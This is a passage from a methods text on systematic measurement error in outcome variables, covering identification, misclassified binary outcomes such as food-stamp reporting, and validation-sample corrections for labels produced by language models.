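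The objection is strongest when a construct allows a range of scales. Each scale is then a possible target, and the analyst can ask which conclusions hold for all of them. In the reading data, white children were ahead at the end of third grade by at least 0.51 standard deviations on all four scales in the table, so a measure showing no gap on that test would be wrong whichever scale is used. But the growth of the gap since kindergarten ranged from 0.05 to 0.64 across the scales. If nothing further narrows the choice of scale, the objector is right that there is no single true amount of growth for a study to have missed, and it is a mistake to report one figure as though there were.

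Researchers can still compare imperfect measures with each other. Jiang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?*, treat a survey question and an AI-generated score as imperfect indicators of the same feature of a person's job. They used each in turn to explain job satisfaction in a Chinese survey. In 48 comparisons, the AI score never produced a significant coefficient with the opposite sign to the survey question's, although its coefficients were mostly smaller. This agreement is convergent evidence, but it would be more persuasive if the two measures had only the construct in common. In this study, the AI score came from the same people's other answers in the same survey.

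## Whether the data can show which error is present

Specification tests can detect functional-form misspecification using only the recorded outcome and the regressors, but detecting systematic error in the outcome also requires an assumption about how the errors arise. If that assumption is false, a correction based on it can make the estimates worse.

### Different truths, identical data

In the illness survey, the true averages are 0, 1 and 4 weeks for people with no, one and two chronic conditions. Suppose this time that people remember short illnesses well but lose count of long ones, so the recorded averages are 0, 1 and 2. A straight line fits these averages perfectly, so RESET will reject it only as often as it rejects any correct equation, usually 5% of the time. The same is true of the tests that can detect every departure from a line. The researcher will correctly conclude that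 m is straight, but m* is curved, and the line predicts 2 weeks of illness for people with two conditions when the true average is 4.

A second population could have exactly the illness that the first population reports, and remember all of it. The line would then be right about both illness and reports. Surveys of the two populations would produce the same data, so the researcher could not work out from the data which population took part.

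A failed test is just as ambiguous. In the earlier example where people with two conditions exaggerated, a test would reject the line. That rejection would be correct for m, but the researcher would then switch to a curve that is further from m* than the line was.

The general argument takes only a few steps. A test is a rule that turns a sample of Y and X into a verdict, so its probability of rejecting depends only on the joint distribution of Y and X, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. Take any joint distribution and any function b(x), and suppose that the true outcome is

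Y* = Y − b(X).

Then m*(x) = m(x) − b(x), and the systematic outcome error is b(x). The joint distribution of Y and X is the same whatever b is, including when b is zero and the records are right on average. A test of b = 0 that gives a false alarm 5% of the time will therefore also reject only 5% of the time when b is enormous. A larger sample does not help, because it only makes the estimate of that distribution more precise.

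Econometricians call two models *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same distribution of the data. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) gives the usual criterion for identification, which goes back to Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950). The data *identify* a quantity if it has the same value in every model that is observationally equivalent to the true one. The data may therefore identify some features of a model and not others. In the illness survey, they identify m but not m*. If the researcher also knows that longer illnesses always lead to longer reports on average, and that reports depend on nothing else, the data may identify the direction in which the length of illness changes with the number of conditions, but not the size of the change.

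That extra knowledge has to come from outside the data, even when the mistake is obvious. A report of 60 weeks' illness in one year must be wrong, but the researcher can tell only by knowing that a year has about 52 weeks.

### Statistical and substantive misspecification

Spanos (2010), in *Statistical Adequacy and the Trustworthiness of Empirical Evidence*, draws a related distinction. Spanos lists four sources of untrustworthy evidence in economics:

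- inaccurate data, which contain systematic errors from the way people collected or compiled them
- incongruous measurement, where the data do not adequately quantify the concepts in the theory
- statistical inadequacy, where the probability assumptions of the model are false for the data
- substantive inadequacy, where the theory differs systematically from whatever actually produced the data, for example because it omits a confounding factor

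The first two roughly match the two parts of systematic outcome error in the previous section, which are error in applying a definition and error in the definition itself. Form error is a kind of statistical inadequacy.

Spanos is mainly concerned with the last two. In his account, economists start from a favourite theory, turn it into an equation and fit it to whatever data are available. The fitted model is usually wrong both statistically and substantively, and they cannot tell which fault caused a bad result. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after Pierre Duhem, who pointed out that a failed prediction counts against a whole group of assumptions without showing which one is false.

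Spanos recommends dealing with the statistical fault first. The analyst builds a model that describes the regularities in the data and tests all its assumptions. The standard linear regression assumes that the outcome is normal, linear in the regressors and independent across observations, that its variance is the same at all values of the regressors, and that the parameters stay the same throughout the sample. The analyst uses the model to judge the theory only after testing these assumptions, because a faulty statistical model makes every later test unreliable. Spanos mentions that a test designed to reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time can instead reject it closer to 99% of the time.

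This procedure can distinguish a bad equation from a bad theory, but it cannot distinguish either from bad measurement. If true log earnings satisfy all five assumptions, so do reports that shrink every difference in log earnings by 15%. An economist whose theory correctly predicts a 10% return to schooling would find 8.5%, see that the statistical model had passed every check, and blame the theory. Spanos illustrates the statistical part of the procedure with graphs of four series whose patterns a reader can recognise without knowing what the series measure. Because the model can describe the data equally well whatever they measure, its success is not evidence that they measure the right thing.

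### Yes-or-no outcomes

Econometricians have tried hardest to find a way round the problem for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether someone changed jobs or received a benefit. The usual model is

P(Y* = 1 | X) = F(α + βX),

where Y* is 1 for a true yes and 0 for a true no, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. In a *probit* model F is the cumulative normal distribution, and in a *logit* model it is F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

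Let a₀ be the probability that a survey records a true no as a yes, and a₁ the probability that it records a true yes as a no. For now, both are the same for everyone. A recorded yes is either a true no that the survey got wrong or a true yes that it got right, so

P(Y = 1 | X) = a₀(1 − F) + (1 − a₁)F = a₀ + (1 − a₀ − a₁)F(α + βX).

Misclassification of this kind can never be classical. The error w = Y − Y* is 0 or 1 when the true answer is no, and 0 or −1 when it is yes. Its average is a₀ in the first case and −a₁ in the second, so it is negatively correlated with the true value unless there are no errors. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (Mondal and Wang, 2024) gives this correlation as the first difficulty in dealing with misreporting. In the notation used earlier for earnings, δ is −(a₀ + a₁). The errors may cancel out in the total number of yeses,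 but they still shrink every difference between groups to 1 − a₀ − a₁ times its true size.

For example, suppose that 60% of households in group A and 40% in group B receive a benefit. The table shows the rates that a survey would record if it missed some recipients but never counted a non-recipient as a recipient.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
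| Survey misses 35% in both groups | 39% | 26% | 13 points |
| Survey misses 25% in A, 50% in B | 45% | 20% | 25 points |
| Survey misses 50% in A, 25% in B | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

When the survey misses 35% of recipients at random, the 20-point gap shrinks to 13 points. An analyst who knew the error rate could divide 13 by 0.65 to recover the true gap. In the last two rows, the error rate depends on the group, and the gap can grow or disappear. With a slightly higher error rate in group A, the gap would change sign.

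Nothing in the recorded rates of 39% and 26% looks wrong. The model has four unknowns (α, β, a₀ and a₁), but there are only two rates from which to estimate them. If X took many values, there would be many recorded rates and still only four unknowns, provided that F were known and the error rates were constant.

### Estimating error rates from the shape of the curve

Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) use this in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*. They choose F in advance and find the values of α, β, a₀ and a₁ that make the recorded answers most probable.

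The method works because misclassification changes the shape of the curve. The true probability runs from 0 to 1, but the recorded probability runs from a₀ to 1 − a₁. If the model implies that some households are almost certain to receive the benefit, but only 65% of them report it, then a₁ must be about 35%. The curve contains some information even without such extreme cases, because a probit or logit curve is steepest where the true probability is one half. With a₀ at zero and a₁ at 35%, the recorded curve is steepest where the recorded probability is 32.5%.

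One ambiguity remains even if F is correct. If the meanings of yes and no in the true outcome are reversed, another set of error rates fits the data equally well. In the mirror-image model of the benefit example, the survey records 65% of true non-recipients as recipients and every true recipient as a non-recipient, and the sign of β is reversed. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), which describes software for correcting misclassified outcomes, calls this label switching and notes that both versions have identical likelihoods. Researchers therefore require a₀ + a₁ to be less than 1. The sum is 0.35 in the original model and 1.65 in its mirror image. Hausman regards the condition as relatively weak, which seems fair, because it requires only that a recorded yes is more likely when the truth is yes than when it is no.

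The reliance on F is more troubling. Suppose the survey is perfectly accurate, but 35% of households would refuse the benefit on principle, however poor they were. The true and recorded probabilities of receiving it are then both 0.65F(α + βX), and the method would estimate that the survey misses 35% of recipients when it misses none. Misreporting and refusal are again observationally equivalent, and the analyst can separate them only by assuming that the true curve rises to 1. A form error in the equation for the true outcome can therefore look exactly like misclassification.

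Much smaller differences in F matter when error rates are small. The normal and logistic curves, suitably scaled, never differ by more than about one percentage point, and few economists have a theory that favours one over the other. Yet Hausman reports simulations from the 1998 paper in which misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes caused significant bias even in large samples.

An error rate of 2% can do this because of people whose true answer is almost certain. If someone has a 0.1% chance of a true yes, and the survey records 2% of true yeses and 2% of true noes wrongly, the chance of a recorded yes is about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. An ordinary probit model makes no allowance for wrong answers, so it assigns these yeses a very low probability. Only a flatter curve can raise that probability, so the estimate of β shrinks.

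Hausman and his two co-authors applied their method to job changes in the Current Population Survey, the American employment survey mentioned earlier. They estimated that the survey recorded 6% of people who had stayed in their jobs as having changed, and 31% of people who had changed as having stayed. Both estimates were precise, and allowing for the errors substantially changed many of the other coefficients.

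They also tried methods that do not fix the exact shape of F, and the estimated error rates were similar. This is reassuring about the normal curve, but these methods still require F to run from 0 to 1 and the error rates to be the same for everyone with the same true answer. Hausman suggests using the estimates of a₀ and a₁ to test whether misclassification is a problem. This tests accurate recording and the assumed form of the true probability together, so if the test rejects, either assumption may be wrong.

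### Checking reports of food stamps

Researchers can use government records to check whether error rates are the same for everyone. Meyer, Mittag and Goerge (2022), in *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation and Their Effects*, studied food stamps, an American programme that helps poor households buy food. They linked the records of everyone who received food stamps in Illinois and Maryland to the answers that households in those states gave to three major surveys in the early 2000s.

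| | American Community Survey | Current Population Survey | Survey of Income and Program Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households receiving food stamps, by the records | 7.5% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Households receiving food stamps, by the survey | 5.7% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| True recipients the survey missed | 33% | 49% | 23% |
| Non-recipients recorded as recipients | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Bad links between surveys and records had misled earlier researchers about earnings, but the links here appear to be good. Nobody could receive food stamps without a Social Security number that matched their name, sex and date of birth, and the federal government audited the records regularly. A few wrong links could not explain why one survey missed twice as many recipients as another, since Meyer and colleagues linked all three surveys to the same records by the same procedure.

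The Survey of Income and Program Participation records almost exactly the right number of households receiving food stamps, but only because its errors offset each other, so a researcher who checked only the total would think the data excellent. The survey misses 23% of recipients. It wrongly counts just 1.6% of non-recipients as recipients, but there are so many non-recipients that these false reports make up about a quarter of the households it records as receiving food stamps.

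The survey agency introduces some of these errors through *imputation*. When a household skips the question, the agency fills in an answer based on those of similar households. Among households with imputed answers, the Current Population Survey missed 80% of true recipients.

The error rates also varied with income, race and other characteristics. Meyer and colleagues compared models of participation based on the survey answers with models based on the records. The surveys understated participation by single parents, non-white households and the elderly. They also understated how steeply participation falls as income rises. But for most variables, including age, education and family type, the coefficients in the survey-based models had the right sign.

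In *What leads to measurement errors?*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2024) used New York State records of food stamps and cash assistance to study why people misreport benefits in surveys. People were more likely to omit a benefit the longer ago they had received it. Others misremembered the dates and reported a benefit that had ended before the survey's reference period. Households that depended heavily on benefits reported them more accurately, presumably because the payments mattered more to them. Households were also more likely to admit to receiving benefits if they lived in areas where many others received them, which suggests that stigma plays a part. Households that refused to answer many of the survey's other questions made more mistakes in reporting benefits.

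Several of these causes of misreporting are also likely to be related to participation, so the constant error rates that Hausman and colleagues assume are implausible for benefits. The remaining issue is how much harm the assumption does.

*Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) estimated models of food-stamp participation with several corrections for misreporting and compared the results with estimates from linked records. Corrections that assumed misreporting was unrelated to the regressors were sensitive to the assumed functional form. When misreporting was related to the regressors, these corrections made the bias worse in every case examined. The published version (Meyer and Mittag, 2017) came to the same conclusion.

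The third row of the table of groups A and B shows how this can happen. The survey misses 25% of recipients in group A and 50% in group B, or 35% of all recipients if the groups are the same size. The recorded gap is 25 points, while the true gap is 20. An analyst who applied the correct overall rate of 35% to both groups would divide the recorded gap by 0.65 and get 38 points, increasing the error from 5 points to 18.

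Corrections that allowed misreporting to depend on the regressors performed well, provided Meyer and Mittag had records for some households or an accurate model of who misreports. Extra information, such as the programme's overall rate of under-reporting, made the results less sensitive to mistakes in that model.

Some surveys check some of the answers they collect. In Ghana, interviewers asked people who said they had national health insurance to show their membership card, but did not check people who said they had none. Denteh and Nguimkeu (2025) study such one-sided checks in *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation*. If the check is reliable, every confirmed yes is true, and the only remaining errors come from people who have insurance but say they do not. Even then, using the confirmed answers in an ordinary probit model does not in general reduce the bias, and it can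 reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

A confirmed yes requires a person both to have insurance and to report it. If educated people have more confirmed yeses, they may be more likely to have insurance or more likely to report it. Denteh and Nguimkeu therefore jointly model who is insured and who reports it. In their simulations, this approach worked well where misreporting was related to true participation, while the method of Hausman and colleagues did badly.

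In the Ghanaian data, education, religion and ethnicity were positively associated with having insurance in the ordinary estimates, but negatively associated in the new ones. This reversal shows that results can depend heavily on how misreporting is treated. It does not establish that the new signs are correct, because there were no independent records to compare them with. Some insured people may also have mislaid their cards. In a 1996 American survey, only about 77% of people who reported private health insurance could produce a card.

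### Variables that affect the truth but not the reporting

A different approach avoids choosing F. It requires a variable Z that affects the true outcome but has no influence on whether people report it correctly. Let p(x, z) be the recorded probability of a yes and p*(x, z) the true one. Then

p(x, z) = a₀(x) + [1 − a₀(x) − a₁(x)] p*(x, z).

The error rates may now depend on the other regressors x in any way, but changing Z while holding x fixed changes only p*, the probability of a true yes. If some values of Z made a true yes impossible and others made it certain, the lowest recorded probability would be a₀(x) and the highest would be 1 − a₁(x), and the analyst could calculate p* everywhere.

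*Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification* (Lewbel, 2000) proved that the data can identify the model even if the analyst knows neither the shape of F nor how the error rates depend on the regressors. Econometricians call this *semiparametric* identification because the analyst specifies only part of the model. The result requires a continuous Z of the kind just described. According to Denteh and Nguimkeu, Lewbel warned that the general case would be impractical to estimate because it involves third derivatives of an unknown function and several rounds of nonparametric regression.

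If Z takes only a few values, it still narrows the possibilities. Mondal and Wang show that p* must lie between

(p − p_min) / (1 − p_min) and p / p_max,

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest recorded probabilities as Z varies. The reasoning is short. As long as a₀ + a₁ is at most 1, the recorded probability can never fall below a₀ or rise above 1 − a₁. So a₀ is at most p_min, and a₁ is at most 1 − p_max. The bounds follow from putting these limits into the formula.

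Suppose a lottery decides who is invited to a training course, and 45% of those invited and 10% of the others say they attended. True attendance was then between 39% and 100% among those invited, and between 0% and 22% among the rest. These ranges do not overlap, so the invitation must have raised attendance. Mondal and Wang also prove that their bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower bounds follow from the same assumptions.

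Mondal and Wang consider random eligibility unlikely to affect misreporting because it is random. Randomness guarantees that people who were invited resemble those who were not, but the invitation itself may still affect how they answer the survey. Someone who accepted an invitation and then skipped the course may be embarrassed to say so, and people who were never invited do not have that reason to misreport.

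Mondal and Wang's other approach uses a variable that affects only the reporting, such as whether the interview takes place in person or by e-mail. If a survey assigns the type of interview at random, this gives a test for outcome error, because the true rates should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. A clear difference in the recorded rates would then show that at least one type of interview produces errors. Similar recorded rates would not rule out errors, since people might hide the truth equally in both. In the surveys that Celhay and colleagues studied, the type of interview was not random, so a difference might only reflect differences between the people interviewed each way.

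Breunig and Martin (2021), in *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable*, extend the idea to numerical outcomes. They write Y* = g(X) + U, where g is the function the analyst wants and U is a disturbance. Their method rests on three main assumptions:

1. *Exclusion*. Some of the regressors do not affect the average report once the true outcome and the other regressors are given.
2. *Monotonicity*. People with higher true outcomes do not report lower ones on average.
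3. *Independence*. The excluded regressors are unrelated to U, given the other regressors.

At least one excluded regressor must also be continuous. In the earlier model of survey earnings, the first assumption means that γ is zero for the excluded regressors. The second lets the error depend on true earnings in a much more general way than the single number δ allows.

With the other regressors held fixed, the average report is then an unknown increasing function of g. The data therefore identify g only up to increasing transformations. They show whether each excluded regressor raises or lowers the outcome, and the relative sizes of the regressors' effects, but not the size of any effect in weeks or pounds. In the illness survey, the three assumptions are not enough to tell 0, 1, 2 from 0, 1, 4, because both sequences are in the same order.

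To recover g itself, Breunig and Martin also assume that the error averages zero at two values of the excluded regressors where g differs, which fixes the scale. They further assume that g is additive, so that one regressor has the same effect whatever the value of another.

Assuming additivity lets the analyst detect compression in reported illness. Suppose that ageing by ten years truly adds the same amount of illness however many chronic conditions a person has. If it adds less to the reports of people who are ill for longer, those reports must compress long illnesses, and the analyst can estimate by how much. But accurate reports would show the same pattern if ageing truly made less difference to people who are already ill. Additivity is an assumption about functional form, and a mistake in it would look like measurement error in the outcome.

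Breunig and Martin applied the method to a German survey that showed people past stock-market returns and then asked what return they expected. The method suits stated expectations because there are no records of what people believe. They found evidence of nonclassical error in the answers. After allowing for it, expectations rose with the returns people had seen, but more slowly at higher returns. The excluded variable was the information shown to respondents, so the result depends on that information changing what people believed without changing how they turned a belief into an answer. This may not hold, because someone who has just read a figure of 8% may well write down something close to 8% whatever they believe.

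## Correcting the outcome with a validation sample

Only government records showed how often the survey answers about food stamps were wrong, and for whom. Researchers without such records can often collect a *validation sample*, a small random subset of units whose outcome they measure carefully. They also measure the outcome cheaply for every unit, use the validation sample to estimate the average error of the cheap measure, and subtract that error from the overall result. Statistical agencies have long corrected census figures this way. Economists have returned to the method because AI models can now label millions of documents or satellite images at little cost, but with unpredictable errors.

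### Estimating an average

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 newspaper articles express uncertainty about economic policy. A language model labels 30% of them as doing so. The researcher picks 500 of the articles at random and asks trained readers to label them using a written definition.

| | Readers: positive | Readers: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 105 | 45 | 150 |
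| Model: negative | 15 | 335 | 350 |
| Total | 120 | 380 | 500 |

The 45 false positives are 9% of the checked articles and the 15 false negatives are 3%, so the model's figure is 6 points too high on average. Subtracting 6 points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 24%.

In symbols, let Yᵢ be the model's label for article i and Vᵢ the readers' label, each equal to 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. With N articles, of which readers check n, the estimate is

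θ̂ = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ − (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Vᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all the articles and the second over the checked ones. Because the checked articles are a random sample, their average error is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the whole collection. The errors need not average zero or be unrelated to anything else, and the researcher doesn't have to know how the model works.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the second sum. The model's labels have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so averaging over 10,000 articles gives a standard error of 0.46 points. The error Y − V is 1 for 9% of articles, −1 for 3% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.06² = 0.116, and averaging over 500 articles gives a standard error of 1.53 points. The combined standard error is about 1.6 points. The exact figure is slightly lower because the two averages share 500 articles. If the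 researcher had used only the readers' labels, the standard error would have been 1.9 points, and reducing it to 1.6 would have required reading about 250 more articles.

The model's labels help because they show whether the checked articles are typical of the full collection, 30% of which the model labels positive. If the model had labeled 32% of the 500 checked articles positive, an estimate from the readers' labels alone would probably have been too high. The correction adjusts for this because the share in the full collection is known.

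Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval would run from 29.1% to 30.9%, which is narrow but wrong, and using a million articles would only make it narrower. The corrected interval runs from about 21% to 27%, and a million articles would reduce the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.5 percentage points. A more precise estimate requires checking more articles or finding a better model.

A poor model can make the corrected estimate less precise than an estimate from the readers' labels alone. If the model had 12% false positives and 8% false negatives, the standard error would be 2.0 points. The researcher can fix this by replacing each model label with the probability that readers would label the article positive. In the table, this probability is 105/150 = 0.70 for articles the model labels positive and 15/350 = 0.043 for the others. Using these probabilities in place of 1 and 0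 reduces the standard error to 1.4 points. Ideally, the researcher estimates them from a separate set of checked articles.

Dell and Rambachan report a formula for what the combined data are then worth:

n × N / (n + (N − n)(1 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation between the model's prediction and the readers' label. Here ρ is 0.71, so the 500 checked articles and the model's labels together are worth about 950 checked articles. Dell and Rambachan say that a couple of hundred good labels are often enough for a yes-or-no outcome if the model is reasonably accurate.

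### Choosing what to check

Random checking may be wasteful if the outcome is rare, because most of the checked units will be obvious negatives. The researcher can instead check some articles with a higher probability than others, provided the estimate allows for it. Let Aᵢ be 1 if readers check article i and 0 otherwise, and let π(Xᵢ) be the probability of a check given the article's known characteristics Xᵢ. The general estimator is

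θ̂ = (1/N) Σ [Yᵢ + Aᵢ(Vᵢ − Yᵢ)/π(Xᵢ)].

Suppose readers check 250 of the 3,000 articles the model labelled positive and 250 of the 7,000 it labelled negative. They would find about 75 false positives and 11 false negatives. Each checked positive represents 12 articles and each checked negative represents 28. With these weights, the full collection contains about 900 false positives and 300 false negatives, and the estimate is again 24%. The standard error falls to about 1.3 points. Without the weights, the researcher would subtract nearly 13 points instead of 6 from the model's 30%.

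The main assumption is that V is *missing at random*. Among articles with the same X, whether readers check an article must be unrelated to what they would find in it. This holds by design if the researcher chooses which articles to check with a random-number generator, but it may fail if readers skip long articles. Every article must also have some chance of being checked. Dell and Rambachan warn against the common practice of checking only texts that contain certain keywords, because a language model's errors probably depend on the words in the text.

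Checking only the model's positives is a similar mistake. In the example, it would reveal the 9% of false positives and none of the 3% of false negatives, giving an estimate of 21%. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, gives a serious example. A language model labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not, and Farahat used the label as a regressor to explain pay. Fewer than 1% of non-remote jobs were mislabelled, so a check of the positives would have been reassuring. But the model missed 55% of remote jobs, and those it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it found. The estimated pay gap was 0.086 in logarithms before correction and 0.14 after. The missed advertisements tended to be long and to mention remote work only once, and long advertisements tended to be for better-paid jobs.

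Farahat's study also illustrates how the labels used to check a model can be wrong. Of the apparent false positives, 86% were remote jobs according to their own text, so the error was in the benchmark field. A reader who could see the salary also appeared to let it affect the labels, though the evidence is only suggestive. A validation sample can correct arbitrary errors in the model's labels only if the careful labels don't contain arbitrary errors of their own.

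The method has several origins. In econometrics, Xiaohong Chen, Han Hong and Elie Tamer's 2005 paper *Measurement Error Models with Auxiliary Data* helped develop the use of a second, better-measured data set. The estimator for a mean follows from general results that Chen, Hong and Alessandro Tarozzi published in 2008. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues gave the version for simple random samples as part of what they call *prediction-powered inference*. Jacob Carlson and Melissa Dell then treated the whole subject as a missing-data problem, in which V is missing for most units and the model fills it in, and derived corrections for most of the methods economists use.

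Carlson and Dell also consider averages of many labels, such as an annual index of policy uncertainty. Correcting each year's average removes the systematic part of its error. The remaining sampling noise is roughly classical, so it does not bias the slope if the index is the outcome of a linear regression.

### Language models as annotators

A slope can be corrected like an average. Its bias is the slope from a regression of the error on the regressors, as the earnings studies showed, and we can run that regression in a validation sample. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, recommend regressing the model's labels on X in the main sample, regressing Y − V on X in the validation sample, and subtracting the second slope from the first. If the model's labels show 8 points more uncertainty in election years, but their average error is 5 points higher in those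 years, the corrected difference is 3 points.

Their experiments show why it's risky to skip this step. They asked several language models to label the policy area of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, then regressed the labels on characteristics of each bill's sponsor, such as party. They repeated this with different prompts, including some with instructions to play an expert or think step by step. In another experiment, they had the models label financial headlines as good or bad news for a company, then regressed share returns on the labels. In both experiments, the estimates varied widely with the model and the prompt, and some changed sign. The definition of a health bill or of good news doesn't determine which prompt to use, so a researcher could choose the one that gives the most attractive result.

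Trained annotators had already labelled the bills, so Ludwig and colleagues could test the correction. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the annotators' labels for 250 of them, and compared the estimated slopes with the slope from the regression that used all the annotators' labels. The uncorrected slopes were often badly biased, and in many cases their 95% confidence intervals missed the true slope far more than 5% of the time. The corrected slopes were close to unbiased, and their intervals contained the true slope about 95% of the time. They were also more precise on average than slopes estimated from the 250 bills alone. With the correction, the slopes from every model and prompt estimate the same quantity, so the choice of model and prompt mainly affects precision.

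In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of uncorrected labels. They replicated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 language models that produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. The error rate varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some classifications of ideology.

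To arrive at the 31% figure, Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if, for instance, a result was statistically significant with one set of labels and not with the other, so a p-value that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 is an error. Error rates approached 70% for results near the significance threshold. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, since more accurate models did better in the study. But deliberate manipulation was easy. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt, a researcher could have produced a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none, and reversed the sign of 68% of the true effects.

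Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about corrections than Ludwig and colleagues. In their tests, corrections reduced false positives to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone produced false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the newspaper example, the standard error was under 0.5 points before the correction and 1.6 after it, so a real difference of 2 points would look clear before the correction and uncertain after it. Much of the lost power was illusory, because the smaller standard error ignored uncertainty about the model's errors. A researcher with 100 checked documents can expect roughly the precision that 100 or 200 documents can give, however many the model has labelled.

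### Outcomes that are predictions by definition

Some outcomes are predictions by definition, so no reader or record can be used to check them. For example, a survey may record one year of income for people of different ages, but the researcher wants to compare incomes over a working life. The researcher estimates how income changes with age for people of each background and adjusts everyone's income accordingly.

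Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas (2026), in *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning*, study outcomes adjusted by machine learning. Machine learning methods reduce variance by allowing some bias, for example by shrinking small effects to zero. The bias carries over into any later estimate that uses the adjusted outcome, and the usual standard errors do not account for it. Estimating the prediction rule on one half of the data and applying it to the other half does not solve the problem.

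They solve this by adding the term α(X)(Y − ĝ(X)) to the equation that defines the estimate, where Y is the observed outcome, ĝ(X) is the machine-learning prediction, and α(X) measures how much the final estimate depends on the prediction at each X. Like the correction with a validation sample, this term uses actual outcomes to offset errors in predicted ones. In simulations, estimates without the term were clearly biased and their confidence intervals contained the true value far less often than they should, while estimates with it had almost no bias.

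Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas then estimated how much of the income inequality in Spain comes from circumstances such as parents' background and place of birth. Their corrected estimate was about 9%, 10 to 14% lower than the estimate from unadjusted incomes. Treating the adjusted incomes as if the survey had recorded them overstated the share by up to 15%.

In the three-part identity, this method deals with the difference between f̂ and m, the average of the recorded outcome. It treats the recorded incomes as correct, so if well-educated people overstate their incomes, the age profiles will include the overstatement and the extra term will not remove it.

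### Several imperfect measurements

A researcher without careful labels may have several careless ones. Schennach explains the general principle that the measurements share the true value but not the noise. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene applied this to observers who classify the same cases and sometimes make mistakes, showing how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing any of the correct labels.

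This can work with three observers because there are as many separate numbers in the data as unknowns. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, and since the shares of the eight add up to one, the data provide seven separate numbers. The seven unknowns are the true share of positives and two error rates for each observer. The method requires that each observer does better than chance and that their errors are independent given the truth. For example, if one observer misses an article that does express uncertainty, that must not make another observer more likely to miss it.

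Suppose three language models each have the error rates in the table above. If their errors are independent, their labels will differ on about 32% of the articles, and a researcher can use the pattern of disagreement to recover the error rates and the true share of 24%. But if all three make exactly the same mistakes, their labels will never differ, and the method will estimate that the models make no errors and that 30% of articles are positive.

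Real language models are somewhere between these extremes. Dell and Rambachan expect shared errors because the models have similar designs, learn from overlapping text, and go through similar training on human feedback, and because some learn directly from the outputs of others. On standard tests, models do tend to fail on the same questions, and more capable models have more similar errors. As models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but comparing them with each other may become less useful for finding the mistakes that remain.

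Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, try to obtain independent errors from a single data set. They split it at random, construct the measure separately on each part, and use one version as an instrument for the other. When they applied this to a study of German parliamentary speeches, the estimated effects of gendered language mostly grew by 50 to 100%. The method requires errors that are unrelated across the versions, and it defines the target as the model's average output. If a model always classifies sarcasm as praise, it will do so in every split, and the method will not count this as an error. The method is mainly useful for mismeasured regressors, since purely random error in an outcome does not bias a linear regression.

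A more cautious approach makes no assumption about how the errors are related. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the models' answers alone are then consistent with any true share of positives from 0 to 100%. This holds however strongly the models agree, because their answers might be unrelated to the truth. The range stays the same even if we assume that positive cases receive at least as many positive labels as negative cases do, because the labels could still be uninformative.

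What does help is outside evidence on accuracy. Suppose a model labels a share s of all cases positive. Suppose also that it correctly labels at least a share a of the true positives and at least a share b of the true negatives. Then s must be at least aθ, where θ is the true share of positives. It can be at most θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b), which would happen if the model caught every true positive and made as many false positives as b allows. Rearranging gives

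(s + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ s/a.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 1,000 responses that experts had checked for toxic content, using labels from three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. The experts judged 65% of the responses toxic, while GPT-4 labelled 56.2% toxic. Allowing for sampling error, GPT-4 correctly labelled at least 75.5% of the toxic responses and at least 82.3% of the others, so the true toxic share lay between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding the other two models did not narrow this range. If the researcher kept only the number of toxic votes for each response, adding them widened the range to between 30.8% and 78.8%.

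These bounds are wide for data with 1,000 expert labels, since the labels alone would give a standard error of 1.5 points. The method is therefore most useful when the evidence on accuracy comes from elsewhere and the researcher is confident only that the model is at least that accurate on the new data.

### Moving a correction to another place

Satellite images often present this problem. A reader can check a newspaper article by rereading it, but checking a family's consumption requires a survey on the ground because a satellite image doesn't show it. Researchers often use satellites because a region is too remote or dangerous to survey. They may have surveys from another region or an earlier year, and must decide what to carry over from them.

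Dell and Rambachan describe two possible assumptions. *Outcome stability* means that units with the same prediction have the same distribution of true outcomes in both places. *Measurement stability* means that units with the same true outcome have the same distribution of predictions in both places.

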